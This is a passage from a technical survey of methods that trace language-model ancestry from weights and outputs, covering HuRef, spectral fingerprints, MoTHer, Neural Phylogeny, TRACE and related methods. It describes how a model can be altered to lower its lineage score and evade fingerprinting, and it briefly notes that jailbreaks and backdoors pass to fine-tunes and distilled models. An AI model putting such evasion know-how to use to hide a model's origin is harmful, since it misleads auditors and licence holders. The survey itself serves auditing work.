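| CodeLlama-7B | 0.336 |
| Seven independent models | 0.0004 or less |

According to the paper's text, all seven independent models scored below 0.00005, but its table lists one of them, OpenLLaMA, at 0.0004. Either way, CodeLlama scored hundreds of times higher than any independent model, even after long further training.

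The formal evidence is weaker than that gap suggests. Reordered copies cannot serve as the reference for an invariant score, because every copy scores the same as the original. Thakur and Khoury therefore have to use independently trained models, and with n of them the p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1). With seven models, the minimum is 1/8, or 0.125. Reaching 0.01 would take 99 independently trained models with the same depth and width, and few architectures are likely to have that many.

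An adversary could also train a model to lower its score. In an experiment on small networks, lowering the score to that of an independent model raised the network's error by 1.5%, and pushing it reliably lower raised the error by 12%. Independent networks there scored 0.084, far above independent Llama-sized models, so a language model would have to lower its score much further to pass as independent. Nobody appears to have measured how much that would raise its error.

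The algebra covers only the hidden units inside each block. A Transformer also has coordinates that run through the whole model, 4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B. Both Zhu and colleagues and Tang and colleagues show that reordering these consistently also preserves the model's function. Such a reordering moves the entries of M to new positions and changes the score. Thakur and Khoury discuss rotations of these coordinates, which would normally change what the model computes, but do not test a plain reordering. An auditor should be able to correct for a reordering by first matching the columns of the two models' embedding tables, which hold a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

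### HuRef and spectral fingerprints

HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, used matrix products earlier and extended them to the tokens. One of its three products is

E W_Qᵀ W_K Eᵀ

where E is the embedding table and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices from the attention part of a block. The result has a row and a column for every token. The vocabulary fixes the order of the tokens, and any reordering of the model's internal coordinates cancels between neighbouring matrices. HuRef then takes the cosine between the two models' products. When Tang and colleagues reordered the units of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in every way they considered, the HuRef score stayed at 1.00, while plain weight cosine fell to 0.09 and 0.04.

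HuRef can fail when a model's weights are changed in a way that preserves its outputs. Zhu and colleagues constructed a version of Llama-2-7B that gives the same outputs as the original but scores only about 0.1 against it on all three HuRef products. Some independent models scored just as high on one of these products. Row matching also failed on this version, but activation matching still identified it.

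Singular values offer another route to invariance, because reordering a matrix's rows or columns leaves them unchanged. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, built a fingerprint from the singular values of the gate matrices. For each matrix they take the largest values, often 64 or 128 of them, and divide each by the total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. They then compute

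f = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The number f roughly counts the directions that matter. Four equal singular values give f = 4, and one large value with three zeros gives f = 1. The method divides the model's layers into eight groups by depth and averages f within each, giving each model a profile of eight numbers. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their profiles.

Because every profile has the same length, the method can compare models of different depths. A version of Mistral-7B with 26 of its 32 layers scored 0.92 against the original. In a first set of 29 pairs, all related and modified models scored above 0.91 and all unrelated ones scored below 0.23. An adapted version of HuRef also separated these pairs perfectly.

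The fingerprint made more errors on a larger set of 120 pairs. With a cut-off of 0.9, it found 27 of the 30 related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of the 90 unrelated ones. The results also depended on how many singular values the researchers kept. With false alarms limited to 1%, the fingerprint found 83% of related pairs using 64 values and 43% using 128. The setting that worked best on these pairs may not work best on others.

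The fingerprint also describes billions of weights with only eight numbers, so a large enough collection is bound to contain unrelated models with similar profiles. The fingerprint seems better suited to picking candidates for closer testing than to settling a dispute. Someone can also lower the score on purpose. One targeted change to the gate matrices brought a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B down to 0.89, just under the cut-off, and raised its perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by about 3%.

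### What long fine-tuning does to the scores

Tang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with six descendants that had received very different amounts of further training:

| Descendant | Further training, in tokens | Weight cosine | HuRef score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 1.000 | 0.999 |
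| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.928 | 0.463 |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.533 | 0.018 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.508 | 0.016 |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely changes weight cosine or HuRef's score. After training on hundreds of billions more tokens, weight cosine falls by about half and HuRef's score falls almost to zero. HuRef's score may fall further because each of its products multiplies four matrices, so changes in any of them compound.

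How strongly a score supports shared ancestry depends on what independent models score, so a lower score is not always weaker evidence. Unrelated pairs in the same study had an average weight cosine of 0.03, so Llemma's 0.51 is still clear evidence of shared ancestry, provided nobody has reordered its units. HuRef's 0.016 is much harder to interpret, since independent models have scored higher in other tests. Row matching gave an extremely small p-value for Llemma because it tests only whether each row's best match is its old counterpart, which can be true even when the row has changed a great deal.

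When Llama-2-7B was compared with smaller models pruned from it, weight cosine was at most 0.03, while HuRef scored between 0.29 and 0.57. An auditor who relied on any single score with a fixed cut-off would miss some related models.

Tang and colleagues propose TrFP, which runs both models on 200 prompts and compares how strongly each layer changes its input. All six fine-tunes in the table scored above 0.999, and the pruned models scored at least 0.88. In a larger test with 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, TrFP classified every pair correctly with a cut-off of 0.5. At the same cut-off, HuRef did not mark any unrelated pair as related, but it missed about 6% of the related pairs. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.003 on HuRef, so a lower cut-off might have caught some of the related pairs it missed.

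Tests that run the models can wrongly report shared ancestry, because unrelated models can behave alike. In the same test, three earlier methods that compare activations found every related pair but also flagged most of the unrelated pairs as related. REEF, one of the three, flagged all 672 unrelated pairs. Training itself seems to be the main cause of these false positives. Across seven unrelated models, the average similarity of internal activations was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the same architectures with random weights.

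Comparing outputs can mislead in the same way. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's predictions differed from Llama 2's more than the predictions of two independent models did. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models through their tokens, gave independent models trained on identical data a higher score (0.48) than fine-tunes of a common base (0.39).

Some methods define a family more broadly than others. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of units that respond together to the same text, and counts Qwen-3B and Qwen-7B as one family. Tang and colleagues treat the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 as unrelated because neither derives from the other. Before relying on a match, an auditor should check whether the method was designed to detect inherited weights or a common developer and training recipe.

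The table compares the main methods. "Running the models" means that the auditor needs internal values from both models as well as their weights.

| Method | Access | Effect of reordering | Error guarantee | Architecture limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance or cosine | Weights | Hides the relationship | None | Same shape |
| Reordered copies | Weights | Hides the relationship but causes no extra false alarms | Exact p-value, at least 1/(T + 1) | Same shape |
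| Row matching | Weights | Hides the relationship but causes no extra false alarms | P-value from a known distribution | Same shape |
| Activation matching | Running the models | None found | None proved; behaved like a p-value on 141 independent pairs | Sizes may differ; models without gated MLPs need a trained substitute |
| Centred block products | Weights | None within a block; reordering the model-wide coordinates changes the score | P-value of at least 1/(n + 1) with n independent models | Residual networks of the same depth and width |
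| HuRef | Weights | None, but some other function-preserving changes defeat it | None | Transformers with comparable vocabularies |
| Spectral fingerprint | Weights | None | None; 4 false alarms in 90 unrelated pairs | Gated MLPs; depth may differ |
| TrFP | Running the models | None | None; no false alarms in 672 unrelated pairs | Tested on Transformers; depth may differ |

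## Finding the parent and building the family tree

Because distance is the same in both directions, the distances among a group of models can fit several family trees. Suppose model B is close to both A and C, while A and C are further apart. B could be A's child and C's parent, C's child and A's parent, or the parent of both.

A set of links joining n models into a tree can give n different model trees, one for each possible root. Choosing the root determines the direction of every link, because all links must point away from the root.

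Distance can be very good at finding which models are linked. Ogawa and colleagues used it to connect the models in 25 families of Llama and Qwen fine-tunes, and recovered every true link. However, each family had only seven or nine models, and the links didn't show which model was the parent.

At ICLR 2025, Horwitz and colleagues presented MoTHer (Model Tree Heritage), a method that links related models mainly by the distance between their weights and uses the kurtosis of the weights to infer which model in each linked pair is the parent.

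### How distance follows the tree

For fully fine-tuned models, MoTHer measures the Euclidean distance between corresponding layers and averages over the L layers:

d(u, v) = (‖u₁ − v₁‖ + … + ‖u_L − v_L‖) / L

On a three-level tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent-child links separating two models. Parents and their children were the closest pairs.

This is probably because separate rounds of fine-tuning make unrelated changes to millions of weights. Such changes are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up as in Pythagoras' theorem. If one round moves a model by 3 and the next moves it by 4, the grandchild is about 5 away from its grandparent, further than either is from the model in between. Two siblings that moved 3 and 4 from their parent are also about 5 apart.

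The pattern fails when siblings move in similar directions. If two siblings moved the same distance from their parent, they are closer to each other than to the parent whenever the cosine between their updates is above 0.5. Horwitz and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning a vision transformer three times with the same recipe and different random seeds. The siblings stayed further from each other than from their parent, so the method still recovered the right tree.

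For LoRA fine-tunes, MoTHer replaces Euclidean distance with the rank of the difference between two models' weights, taking the highest rank across the fine-tuned layers. If every update has rank 16 and no two overlap, a parent and child differ by rank 16, siblings by rank 32, and models three steps apart by rank 48. In a collection of LoRA models with varied ranks, switching back to Euclidean distance lowered the accuracy of the recovered trees from 1.0 to 0.78.

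### Kurtosis and the kind of training

The direction score of a model is the kurtosis of its weights, added up over the chosen layers:

k(u) = Σ E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w stands for each weight in a layer, μ is the mean of those weights, E is the average over the layer, and the sum is over all layers. A layer with ten weights, four at 1, four at −1, one at 3 and one at −3, has a kurtosis of about 2.5. If the two extreme weights shrink to 2 and −2, the kurtosis falls to about 1.6. Kurtosis measures how far the extreme weights stand out relative to the rest, so doubling all ten weights would leave it unchanged.

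Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises during broad, general training and falls during specialised training. Their unproven intuition is that a large, varied dataset pushes weights toward more diverse values, including extreme ones, while a narrow task needs less variety.

The user has to specify which kind of training took place, and the kinds do not always correspond to pre-training and fine-tuning. Versions 1.1 to 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, for example, build on one another, but each is a general-purpose model, so the researchers labelled them all as generally trained. A language model further trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of code would be harder to label.

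The evidence for the rule that kurtosis falls during fine-tuning comes from vision models whose weights were saved along the way. Of the four statistics compared (variance, skewness, entropy and kurtosis), only kurtosis moved almost steadily in one direction for every base model. The researchers also fine-tuned five models at each of nine learning rates. Kurtosis fell steadily at the seven rates where training succeeded, but not at the two highest, 0.005 and 0.01, where the models stayed below 20% accuracy. Once a model had stopped improving, its kurtosis became noisy, so the rule may fail to order two checkpoints from late in the same run.

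There is less evidence from language models. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) tracked a related quantity, the kurtosis of neuron weights after projection onto the model's vocabulary, through the pre-training of OLMo-2 7B. This kurtosis rose sharply early on and then levelled off, which fits the rising half of the rule but helps little in ordering later checkpoints. Nobody appears to have tested MoTHer's rule on language models trained with reinforcement learning, and it isn't obvious which label such training should get.

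### From distances to a tree

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the models into families by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every model on its own and repeatedly joins the closest groups. The user supplies the number of families.
2. Within each family, compute the distance between every pair of models.
3. For every possible arrow from a model i to a model j, check whether it agrees with the kurtosis rule. In specialised training the parent should have the higher kurtosis, and in general training the lower.
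4. Add a fixed penalty to the cost of every arrow that breaks the rule.
5. Find the minimum directed spanning tree, the cheapest set of arrows in which one model has no parent, every other model has exactly one, and all of them descend from the root.

Steps 2 to 4 produce the cost of each arrow:

M_ij = D_ij + λ(K_ij ⊕ T_ij)

D_ij is the distance between models i and j. K_ij is 1 if model i has lower kurtosis than model j and 0 otherwise, and T_ij is 1 for general training and 0 for specialised. The operator ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. The penalty λ is 0.3 times the average entry of the distance matrix. Horwitz and colleagues chose 0.3 arbitrarily, after finding that their results hardly changed for multipliers between 0 and 5.

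The Chu–Liu–Edmonds algorithm finds the tree. In its usual form, it selects the lowest-value arrow pointing to each model. If some of the selected arrows form a loop, the algorithm treats the loop as a single model, finds the way to break it that adds least to the total value, and continues until no loops remain.

### Four models worked through

Suppose four models, A to D, belong to one family and their training was specialised. The distances are AB 1.0, AC 1.1, AD 1.5, BC 1.6, BD 0.9 and CD 2.0. The kurtosis scores are 9.0 for A, 8.6 for B, 8.5 for C and 8.3 for D.

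The six distances add up to 8.1. Each appears twice in the four-by-four matrix, whose diagonal counts as zero here, so the average entry is 16.2/16, or 1.0125. Multiplying by 0.3 gives a penalty of about 0.304. The arrows then cost:

| From | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.304 | – | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 1.404 | 1.904 | – | 2.0 |
| D | 1.804 | 1.204 | 2.304 | – |

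The lowest-cost arrow into C comes from A, and the lowest-cost arrow into D comes from B. The lowest-cost arrows into A and B come from each other, which makes a loop, so one of them has to be the root. Dropping the arrow into A leaves A → B, A → C and B → D, at a total cost of 3.0. Dropping the arrow into B instead would give a total of 3.304, so A is the root.

If A's kurtosis drops from 9.0 to 8.55, just below B's, the arrow from A to B breaks the rule and has a value of 1.304, while the arrow from B to A has a value of only 1.0. The tree with the lowest total becomes B → A, A → C and B → D, again at 3.0. The three links are the same as before, but the root has moved to B. Only the order of the kurtosis scores matters, so a gap of 0.05 has as much effect as a gap of 0.4.

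A wrong label distorts the tree more. If the user wrongly labels the training as general, and the scores are the original ones, the tree with the lowest total is D → B → A → C, at 3.304. D, which was A's grandchild, becomes the ancestor of all the others.

Kurtosis errors can also change the links. If A's score were 8.2, the lowest of the four, any tree built from the three shortest links would break the rule at least once, so its total would be at least 3.304. Making B the parent of the other three never breaks the rule and gives a total of 3.5. With a penalty above 0.5, the algorithm would return that tree, which wrongly attaches C to B.

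A missing model causes a different kind of error. Without A, the original scores give B → D and B → C, for a total of 2.5. This tree shows C as B's child, although C is really B's sibling. The algorithm assigns a parent to every model except the root, and its output doesn't show when the true parent is missing. An auditor who suspects that an ancestor was never released should read an arrow as "closest available relative".

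### Accuracy on known families

Horwitz and colleagues built four collections of 105 models each. Each collection has five trees, and each tree has a public vision transformer as its root, with four children and sixteen grandchildren. All five roots share one architecture, with about 86 million weights. A predicted link between parent and child counts as correct only if its direction is also right.

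| Collection | Accuracy, whole collection | Accuracy, weakest tree |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, ranks from 8 to 64 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| LoRA, all rank 16 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| LoRA and full fine-tuning mixed | 0.83 | 0.9 |

The last row is inconsistent. All five mixed trees scored 0.9, so the average should be 0.9, as the paper's text says, but its table lists 0.83 for the whole collection. Faulty clustering could lower the overall score, but the paper reports perfect clustering. The more cautious figure to use is 0.83.

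Under full fine-tuning, two trees scored 0.85, with 3 of the 20 arrows wrong in each. The researchers attribute these errors to the kurtosis scores. However, choosing the wrong root reverses only the arrows between the true root and the chosen one, and a three-level tree has at most two of those. At least one arrow in each tree must therefore join the wrong pair of models, perhaps because the penalty weighed too heavily against the correct link.

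Some of the models may also have trained badly. The paper lists 0.006 and 0.009 among the learning rates for this collection. Both lie between the two rates at which kurtosis stopped falling steadily in the separate test.

A larger tree had 121 vision transformers in five levels, with three children for every model above the bottom level. Accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.85 for the smaller tree with the same root. About 25 of the 120 arrows were wrong, and a wrong root could account for at most four of them. If errors were spread evenly and independently, all four arrows from the root to a model at the bottom would be right only about 39% of the time, so a single arrow is much more reliable than a whole line of descent.

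The method recovered a tree of 21 ResNet-50 image classifiers perfectly. On the five Stable Diffusion versions, it got three of the four arrows right but made version 1.4 a descendant of version 1.3, when the two are siblings. The error came from the distance, and the kurtosis order was correct.

To test MoTHer on damaged weights, the researchers made another collection of 105 fully fine-tuned models, on which it scored 0.89. Deleting the smallest 90% of the weights lowered this to 0.85, and deleting 99% lowered it to 0.68, still far above the 0.05 or so expected from guessing. These scores are averages, and one tree did much worse, falling from 0.85 to 0.45 when 95% of the weights were deleted. Storing about half of the models at 16-bit or 8-bit precision lowered the score by less than one percentage point. The quantized versions replaced the originals, so this test did not cover the common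 case in which a collection contains both a model and its quantized copy.

The researchers made these tests easier by telling the method how many families there were, labelling the training correctly, and including every model's parent in the collection. Clustering seems to be the easiest part, since it remained highly accurate with as few as ten models spread over five families. For 10,000 simulated models, computing the distances and clustering took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. An auditor with a folder of unlabelled models doesn't know the number of families, but pairwise lineage tests could supply it by showing which models are related.

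### Using the size of the weights instead

*Neural Phylogeny* (Yu and Wang, 2025) proposed a way to tell parent from child without a label for the kind of training. The method computes each model's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and takes the model with the smaller norm as the parent.

Their reasoning starts from a network's random initial weights θ₀. If training has changed them by Δ, the squared norm is

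‖θ₀ + Δ‖² = ‖θ₀‖² + 2θ₀ · Δ + ‖Δ‖²

The first term is fixed, and the middle term is close to zero because the initial weights are small and random. The last term grows during training. Yu and Wang prove this growth for an idealised, very wide network trained on squared error, and extend the result to light weight decay, a common setting that keeps pulling weights toward zero.

The proof fits pre-training better than fine-tuning. A fine-tune starts from trained weights, so the middle term may not be small. If fine-tuning partly undoes earlier training, that term is negative and the norm can shrink. In the paper's test on eight small image classifiers and 32 fine-tunes of them, however, the norm rose during both pre-training and fine-tuning.

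An appendix describes an earlier version of the method, which measured each model's distance from a made-up random initialisation, z. The two versions are nearly the same because a random z is almost perpendicular to any trained model's weights, θ. The squared distance is therefore roughly ‖θ‖² + ‖z‖², and ‖z‖² is the same for every model.

Yu and Wang then tested the norm on 461 public fine-tunes from Hugging Face, each paired with its known parent. Random guessing would be right half the time.

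| Parent | Correct direction from the norm |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 97.3% |
| Llama 2 | 88.6% |
| Llama 3 | 58.0% |

The Llama 3 result is little better than a coin toss, and the paper does not explain it. The researchers also used 10% of the models, with known answers, to choose which weights to measure, so someone with no labelled examples might do worse.

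The two direction rules are hard to reconcile. When weights average close to zero, as they usually do, their variance is roughly the squared norm divided by the number of weights. Yet Horwitz and colleagues rejected variance because it did not change consistently during fine-tuning. Each rule has thus worked on some families and failed on others, and no published work appears to compare them on the same language models.

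Yu and Wang built the norm into standard clustering methods to find families as well as directions. Each cluster has one parent and its direct children, so the output cannot show grandchildren. The results depended heavily on the random starting point. With k-means, the best of ten runs on the Llama models was 97.7% accurate, but the average was 48.8%.

They also trained a neural network to compare two models' weights and predict which, if either, was the parent of the other. On public models it always recognised whether a pair was related, and it got the direction right for 97% to 99% of the Stable Diffusion pairs and 80% of the Llama 3 pairs. The fine-tunes were new to the detector, but their parents had appeared in its training data, so the test doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar family. Accuracy fell sharply when the architecture changed. A detector trained on simple fully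 connected networks was 62% accurate on vision transformers, compared with 89% for one trained on vision transformers and 74% for the best clustering method.

### Choosing a parent from a shortlist

Direction is no longer a problem when the investigator already has a list of possible parents and one known child. Yu and Wang, in *Neural Lineage* (2024), studied this narrower task. Their method asks what each candidate would have become if small changes to its weights had turned it into the child:

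predicted output = f_p(x) + ∇f_p(x) · (θ_c − θ_p)

Here f_p(x) is the candidate's output for an input x, ∇f_p(x) is how fast that output changes with each weight, and θ_c − θ_p is the child's weights minus the candidate's. The candidate whose predicted outputs best match the child's real outputs is the likely parent.

Suppose a toy network has one weight w and outputs w². The true parent has w = 1 and the child has w = 1.1, so their outputs are 1 and 1.21, a difference of 0.21. At w = 1 the output changes twice as fast as the weight, so the predicted output for the child is 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2, which is off by only 0.01. The same calculation from a false candidate with w = 2 gives 4 + 4 × (−0.9) = 0.4, which is off by 0.81.

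In a test with seven candidate parents, all ResNet-18 image classifiers, comparing outputs alone found the right parent for 90% of the models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The prediction step raised this to 95%, and a trained detector reached 99.9%. It also helped identify distant ancestors, finding the original ancestor after three rounds of fine-tuning 97% of the time, compared with 86% without it.

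The prediction step often helped less, adding about three percentage points on average across the classification tests. For fully connected networks fine-tuned on pictures of clothing, it found the parent only 27% of the time, while the trained detector found it 98% of the time. On image segmentation models, even the trained detector was right only 38% of the time.

Unlike MoTHer, this approach requires the investigator to have data from the child's fine-tuning, run the models, and compute gradients. It also always selects the best match from the list of candidates, even if the true parent isn't on it.

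*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) avoids both problems with a tool that compares samples of the weights and can report that nothing matches. In their test, the tool picked the right base from eight candidates for all 13 related models, though it can report a tie when two candidates are close relatives, such as versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B.

### Predicting missing links on Hugging Face

Public repositories are messier than any of these test collections. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) proposes mapping all public models, and an appendix gives a method for inferring undocumented parents. The method starts from weight distance, computed on a sample of 100 neurons per model, and adds rules based on how people use Hugging Face.

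A quantized model is almost the same distance from every other model as its original is, so distance is little help in deciding which of the two is a fine-tune's parent. But among more than 400,000 documented relationships, 99.41% of quantized models had no children. The method therefore never makes a quantized model or an exact duplicate a parent.

Upload dates replace kurtosis as the main way to tell which model in a pair is the parent. In 99.73% of documented pairs, the parent appeared on the site before the child. The method processes models in upload order and looks for each one's parent among the earlier ones.

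Dates also help in two cases where distance alone can mislead. A developer may train many models from one parent with slightly different settings, producing a "fan" of siblings. Their updates can be so similar that they are closer to each other than to the parent. Or the developer may upload successive checkpoints from one training run, which form a chain, or "snake". The method finds each model's five nearest neighbours. If the neighbours closest in weight are also closest in time, it treats the pattern as a snake and chooses the nearest model as the parent. Otherwise it treats the pattern as a fan and chooses the oldest neighbour.

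This was tested on three real families and compared with MoTHer. The "most popular parent" column shows the result of assigning every model to the parent with the most known children.

| Family | Atlas method | MoTHer | Most popular parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78.9% | 32.8% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.4% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 85.1% | 50.5% | 36.8% |

MoTHer was far less accurate here than on vision transformers, and on the Llama family it did worse than the crude guess. Horwitz and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker predictions of direction. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the kurtosis rule, because MoTHer also lacks the rules about copies and treats every family as a tree. Those differences greatly affect accuracy. When the researchers removed only the rule about quantized models from their own method, its accuracy on the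 Llama family fell from 80.4% to 36.6%.

Not every rule helped everywhere. Removing the one about exact duplicates raised accuracy on Stable Diffusion 2 from 85.1% to 88.8%.

The correct answers in this test came from the base_model field that uploaders fill in, so some apparent errors may be uploaders' mistakes. Before testing, the researchers kept at most three childless models under each parent, so the scores may differ on a complete family, where one popular model can have thousands of children.

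For an auditor, the larger limitation is that upload dates are not evidence from the weights. If a company fine-tunes a private model, publishes the result, and releases the private parent a year later, the dates will put the two in the wrong order. When the root of a family is certain, as with a well-documented base such as Llama 2, orienting the links requires neither dates nor kurtosis, because distance determines the links and each one points away from the root.

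## Merged models, distilled models and models seen only through an API

Methods that build a family tree from weights assign every model one parent, chosen from the models available. Merged models have two or more parents, and a developer may never release some of a model's ancestors. A model can also learn from another model without receiving any of its weights. Many commercial models have no public weights to compare.

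### Merged models

The simplest merge is an average of two models:

W = 0.5A + 0.5B

If A and B are fine-tunes of a base O, and W is a merge of A and B, the true history has four arrows (O to A, O to B, A to W and B to W). A tree of four models has only three, so every tree leaves out at least one true relationship.

A tree built from distances can reverse the relationship between a merged model and its parents. Suppose that fine-tunes A and B each moved 1 unit from their base O, in perpendicular directions, and that W is the average of A and B. A and B are then about 1.41 apart, while W is only about 0.71 from each of O, A and B. The three shortest links all connect to W, so a tree built from them and rooted at O shows W as a child of O and the parent of A and B.

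MoTHer's kurtosis rule would not fix this example. Suppose the scores rank O highest and W lowest, as they should for specialised training. Each of the two backwards arrows then adds 0.21 to the wrong tree's total, bringing it to 2.54. That is still lower than the total for any tree that makes both A and B children of O, which is at least 2.71.

An investigator who suspects a particular merge can test for it by finding the multiples of A and B whose sum is closest to W. If nobody trained the model after merging, the sum will match W almost exactly, and a match that close across millions of weights is very unlikely to be chance. Further training makes the match less exact, so the investigator then has to judge how much of W the two candidates account for.

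Horwitz and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on merges that had received further training. They took three unrelated vision transformers, known as ImageNet, DINO and MAE, and averaged each pair. They then fine-tuned five models from each of the three originals and each of the three merges, 30 in all. Clustering sorted the 30 models into the correct six groups. To identify the parents, the researchers averaged the five fine-tunes of each original and measured the cosine similarity between those averages and the merged models:

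| Merge | Similarity to its two parents | Similarity to the third original |
|---|---|---|
| DINO + MAE | 0.940 (MAE), 0.303 (DINO) | −0.001 |
| ImageNet + MAE | 0.847 (ImageNet), 0.524 (MAE) | −0.0002 |
| ImageNet + DINO | 0.976 (ImageNet), 0.192 (DINO) | −0.001 |

The two highest values identified both parents of every merged model, but they do not measure how much each parent contributed. Every merge was half and half, so a value of 0.192 for DINO does not mean that the model is 19% DINO. The values differ because the parents' weights differ in overall magnitude. When two perpendicular vectors are averaged, the result points closer to the one with the larger magnitude, and the figures in the table fit ImageNet weights with about five times the magnitude of DINO's.

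People more often merge fine-tunes of one base than unrelated models, because unrelated models keep their hidden units in different orders and simply averaging their weights rarely works without retraining. The experiment did not cover merges of fine-tunes from the same base, whose parents are harder to identify. These fine-tunes have nearly the same weights, so a merge of any two has a cosine close to 1 with every model in the family. Subtracting the base's weights first should help, since it leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning, but the investigator needs the base to do this.

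### Models that inherit only a part

Thakur and Khoury tested whether their lineage score, which compares centred products of each block's matrices, rises with the share of a model taken from another model. They used small networks of 16 blocks. In some, they copied 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16 blocks from a reference model into an independent one. In others, they averaged the two models, giving the reference a weight of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

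Across the 40 resulting pairs, the score rose almost steadily with the inherited share (rank correlation 0.96 for both copied blocks and averages). Plain weight cosine did equally well, at 0.98 and 0.96, because nobody had reordered the hidden units. A distance based on singular values tracked the inherited share closely for copied blocks but only weakly for averages, where its correlation was 0.23.

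For the yes-or-no part of the test, the researchers counted a pair as related only if at least half of the model came from the reference. A model with four blocks copied from the reference, a quarter of its total, therefore counted as unrelated. That threshold suits a benchmark, but an auditor should consider what the finding is for before adopting it.

The score also does not rise in proportion to the share in a merge. It multiplies two matrices from each block, and each matrix contains the reference's weights scaled by its share w. If the two source models are about equally large and have nothing in common, the expected score is

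w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

This gives 0.5 for an equal merge but only 0.1 when the reference supplied a quarter of the weights, so a merged model can score low even when the reference contributed substantially.

When someone may have assembled a model from parts, the tests by Zhu and colleagues are a better choice than Thakur and Khoury's overall score. The tests give a separate p-value for each block or matrix, so they can identify the inherited blocks, which the overall score does not.

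### When an intermediate model is missing

Suppose a company fine-tunes model A to make B, keeps B private, and releases one fine-tune of it, C. A tree built from the released models shows an arrow from A to C. A is an ancestor of C, as the arrow indicates, but it is C's grandparent rather than its parent.

An unreleased model with two released children causes more trouble, because the shortest tree can present the siblings as parent and child. Suppose the unreleased model B is 2 units from A, its children C and D are each 1 unit from B, and all the changes are perpendicular. C and D are then 1.41 units apart and each is 2.24 units from A, so the shortest tree links A to one of them and that one to the other. When the changes are perpendicular and C and D are equally far from B, this error occurs whenever B is farther from A than from its children.

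If C were D's parent, the changes from A to C and from C to D should be nearly perpendicular, which would put D about 2.65 from A. The measured distance is only 2.24. This shortfall suggests that C and D share a step that is missing from the collection, although they could also have learned similar things in separate training.

In a family of LoRA models where every known update has rank 16, a model that differs from its nearest ancestor by rank 32 may have an unreleased parent in between. It may also come from a single rank-32 update, and training records can help distinguish the two cases.

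### Distilled models

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer may use the teacher's written answers or the probabilities it assigns to each token. If the student starts from random weights, it inherits none of the teacher's weights. The teacher's outputs influence how the student's weights change during training, but the order of the student's hidden units comes from its own random initialization. By the definition used for lineage tests, the two models are independent.

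Thakur and Khoury's experiment with small GPT-2-style models supports this. Distilled students had an average lineage score of 0.002 with their teachers, about the same as independently trained models. Students and teachers agreed on the most likely next token 79% of the time, but this was only 1.4 percentage points more than for independent models, because all the models were trained on the same collection of simple stories. The experiment is good evidence that distillation leaves no trace in the weights, but it provides little evidence about students that imitate their teachers closely.

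A released model called "distilled" is often an existing model trained further on another model's output. DeepSeek made its R1 distillations this way, by training Qwen and Llama models on samples generated with R1. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B therefore inherits its weights from Llama-3.1-8B and some of its behaviour from R1. A test that compares weights should detect the Llama ancestry but not the connection to R1.

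Whether an auditor should look for reused weights or distillation depends on the question. Enforcing a licence on released weights requires evidence that someone reused them, whereas distillation can break a rule against training on a service's outputs even if the models share no weights. Safety problems can spread through either weight reuse or distillation. Tan and colleagues showed that jailbreaks found on a parent model often work on its fine-tunes, and *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on passing backdoors from one language model to another through distillation.

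Similar behaviour does not prove distillation either, because shared training data can produce it. *TokenPrint* compared models that three organisations had trained separately on the Pile, a public text collection. The score was the overlap between two models' most likely tokens, minus the overlap expected from their vocabularies alone. The Pythia models scored 0.43 both with one another and with RWKV, which is not a Transformer. They scored 0.35 with Cerebras-GPT, which uses a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). Pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.15.

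### TRACE: a family tree from probabilities

Some services reveal the probability that a model assigns to a text the user supplies. Ogawa and colleagues use this grey-box access in TRACE, a method for finding parents and children without seeing any weights. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the examples a model trains on. A child starts from its parent's weights, so it should keep much of the increase on its parent's training examples and gain another on its own. The parent gains nothing from its child's training, and TRACE uses this difference to tell which model is the parent.

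For an input x and a target answer y, let S_m(x, y) be the average log-probability that model m assigns to each token of y, given x and the tokens before it. Log-probabilities are negative, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. For each task τ, such as summarising articles, the investigator needs a set of test examples. The deviation from model f to model m is the average improvement on them:

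δ_τ(f → m) = average of [S_m(x, y) − S_f(x, y)]

If f is m's parent, the deviation should be clearly positive for the one task used to train m and near zero for the rest. If f is a more distant ancestor, two or more tasks should have improved. If f is m's descendant, at least one task should be worse, because m never had f's later training. For siblings and cousins, some tasks should be better and others worse. The edge score turns this pattern into a number:

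s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

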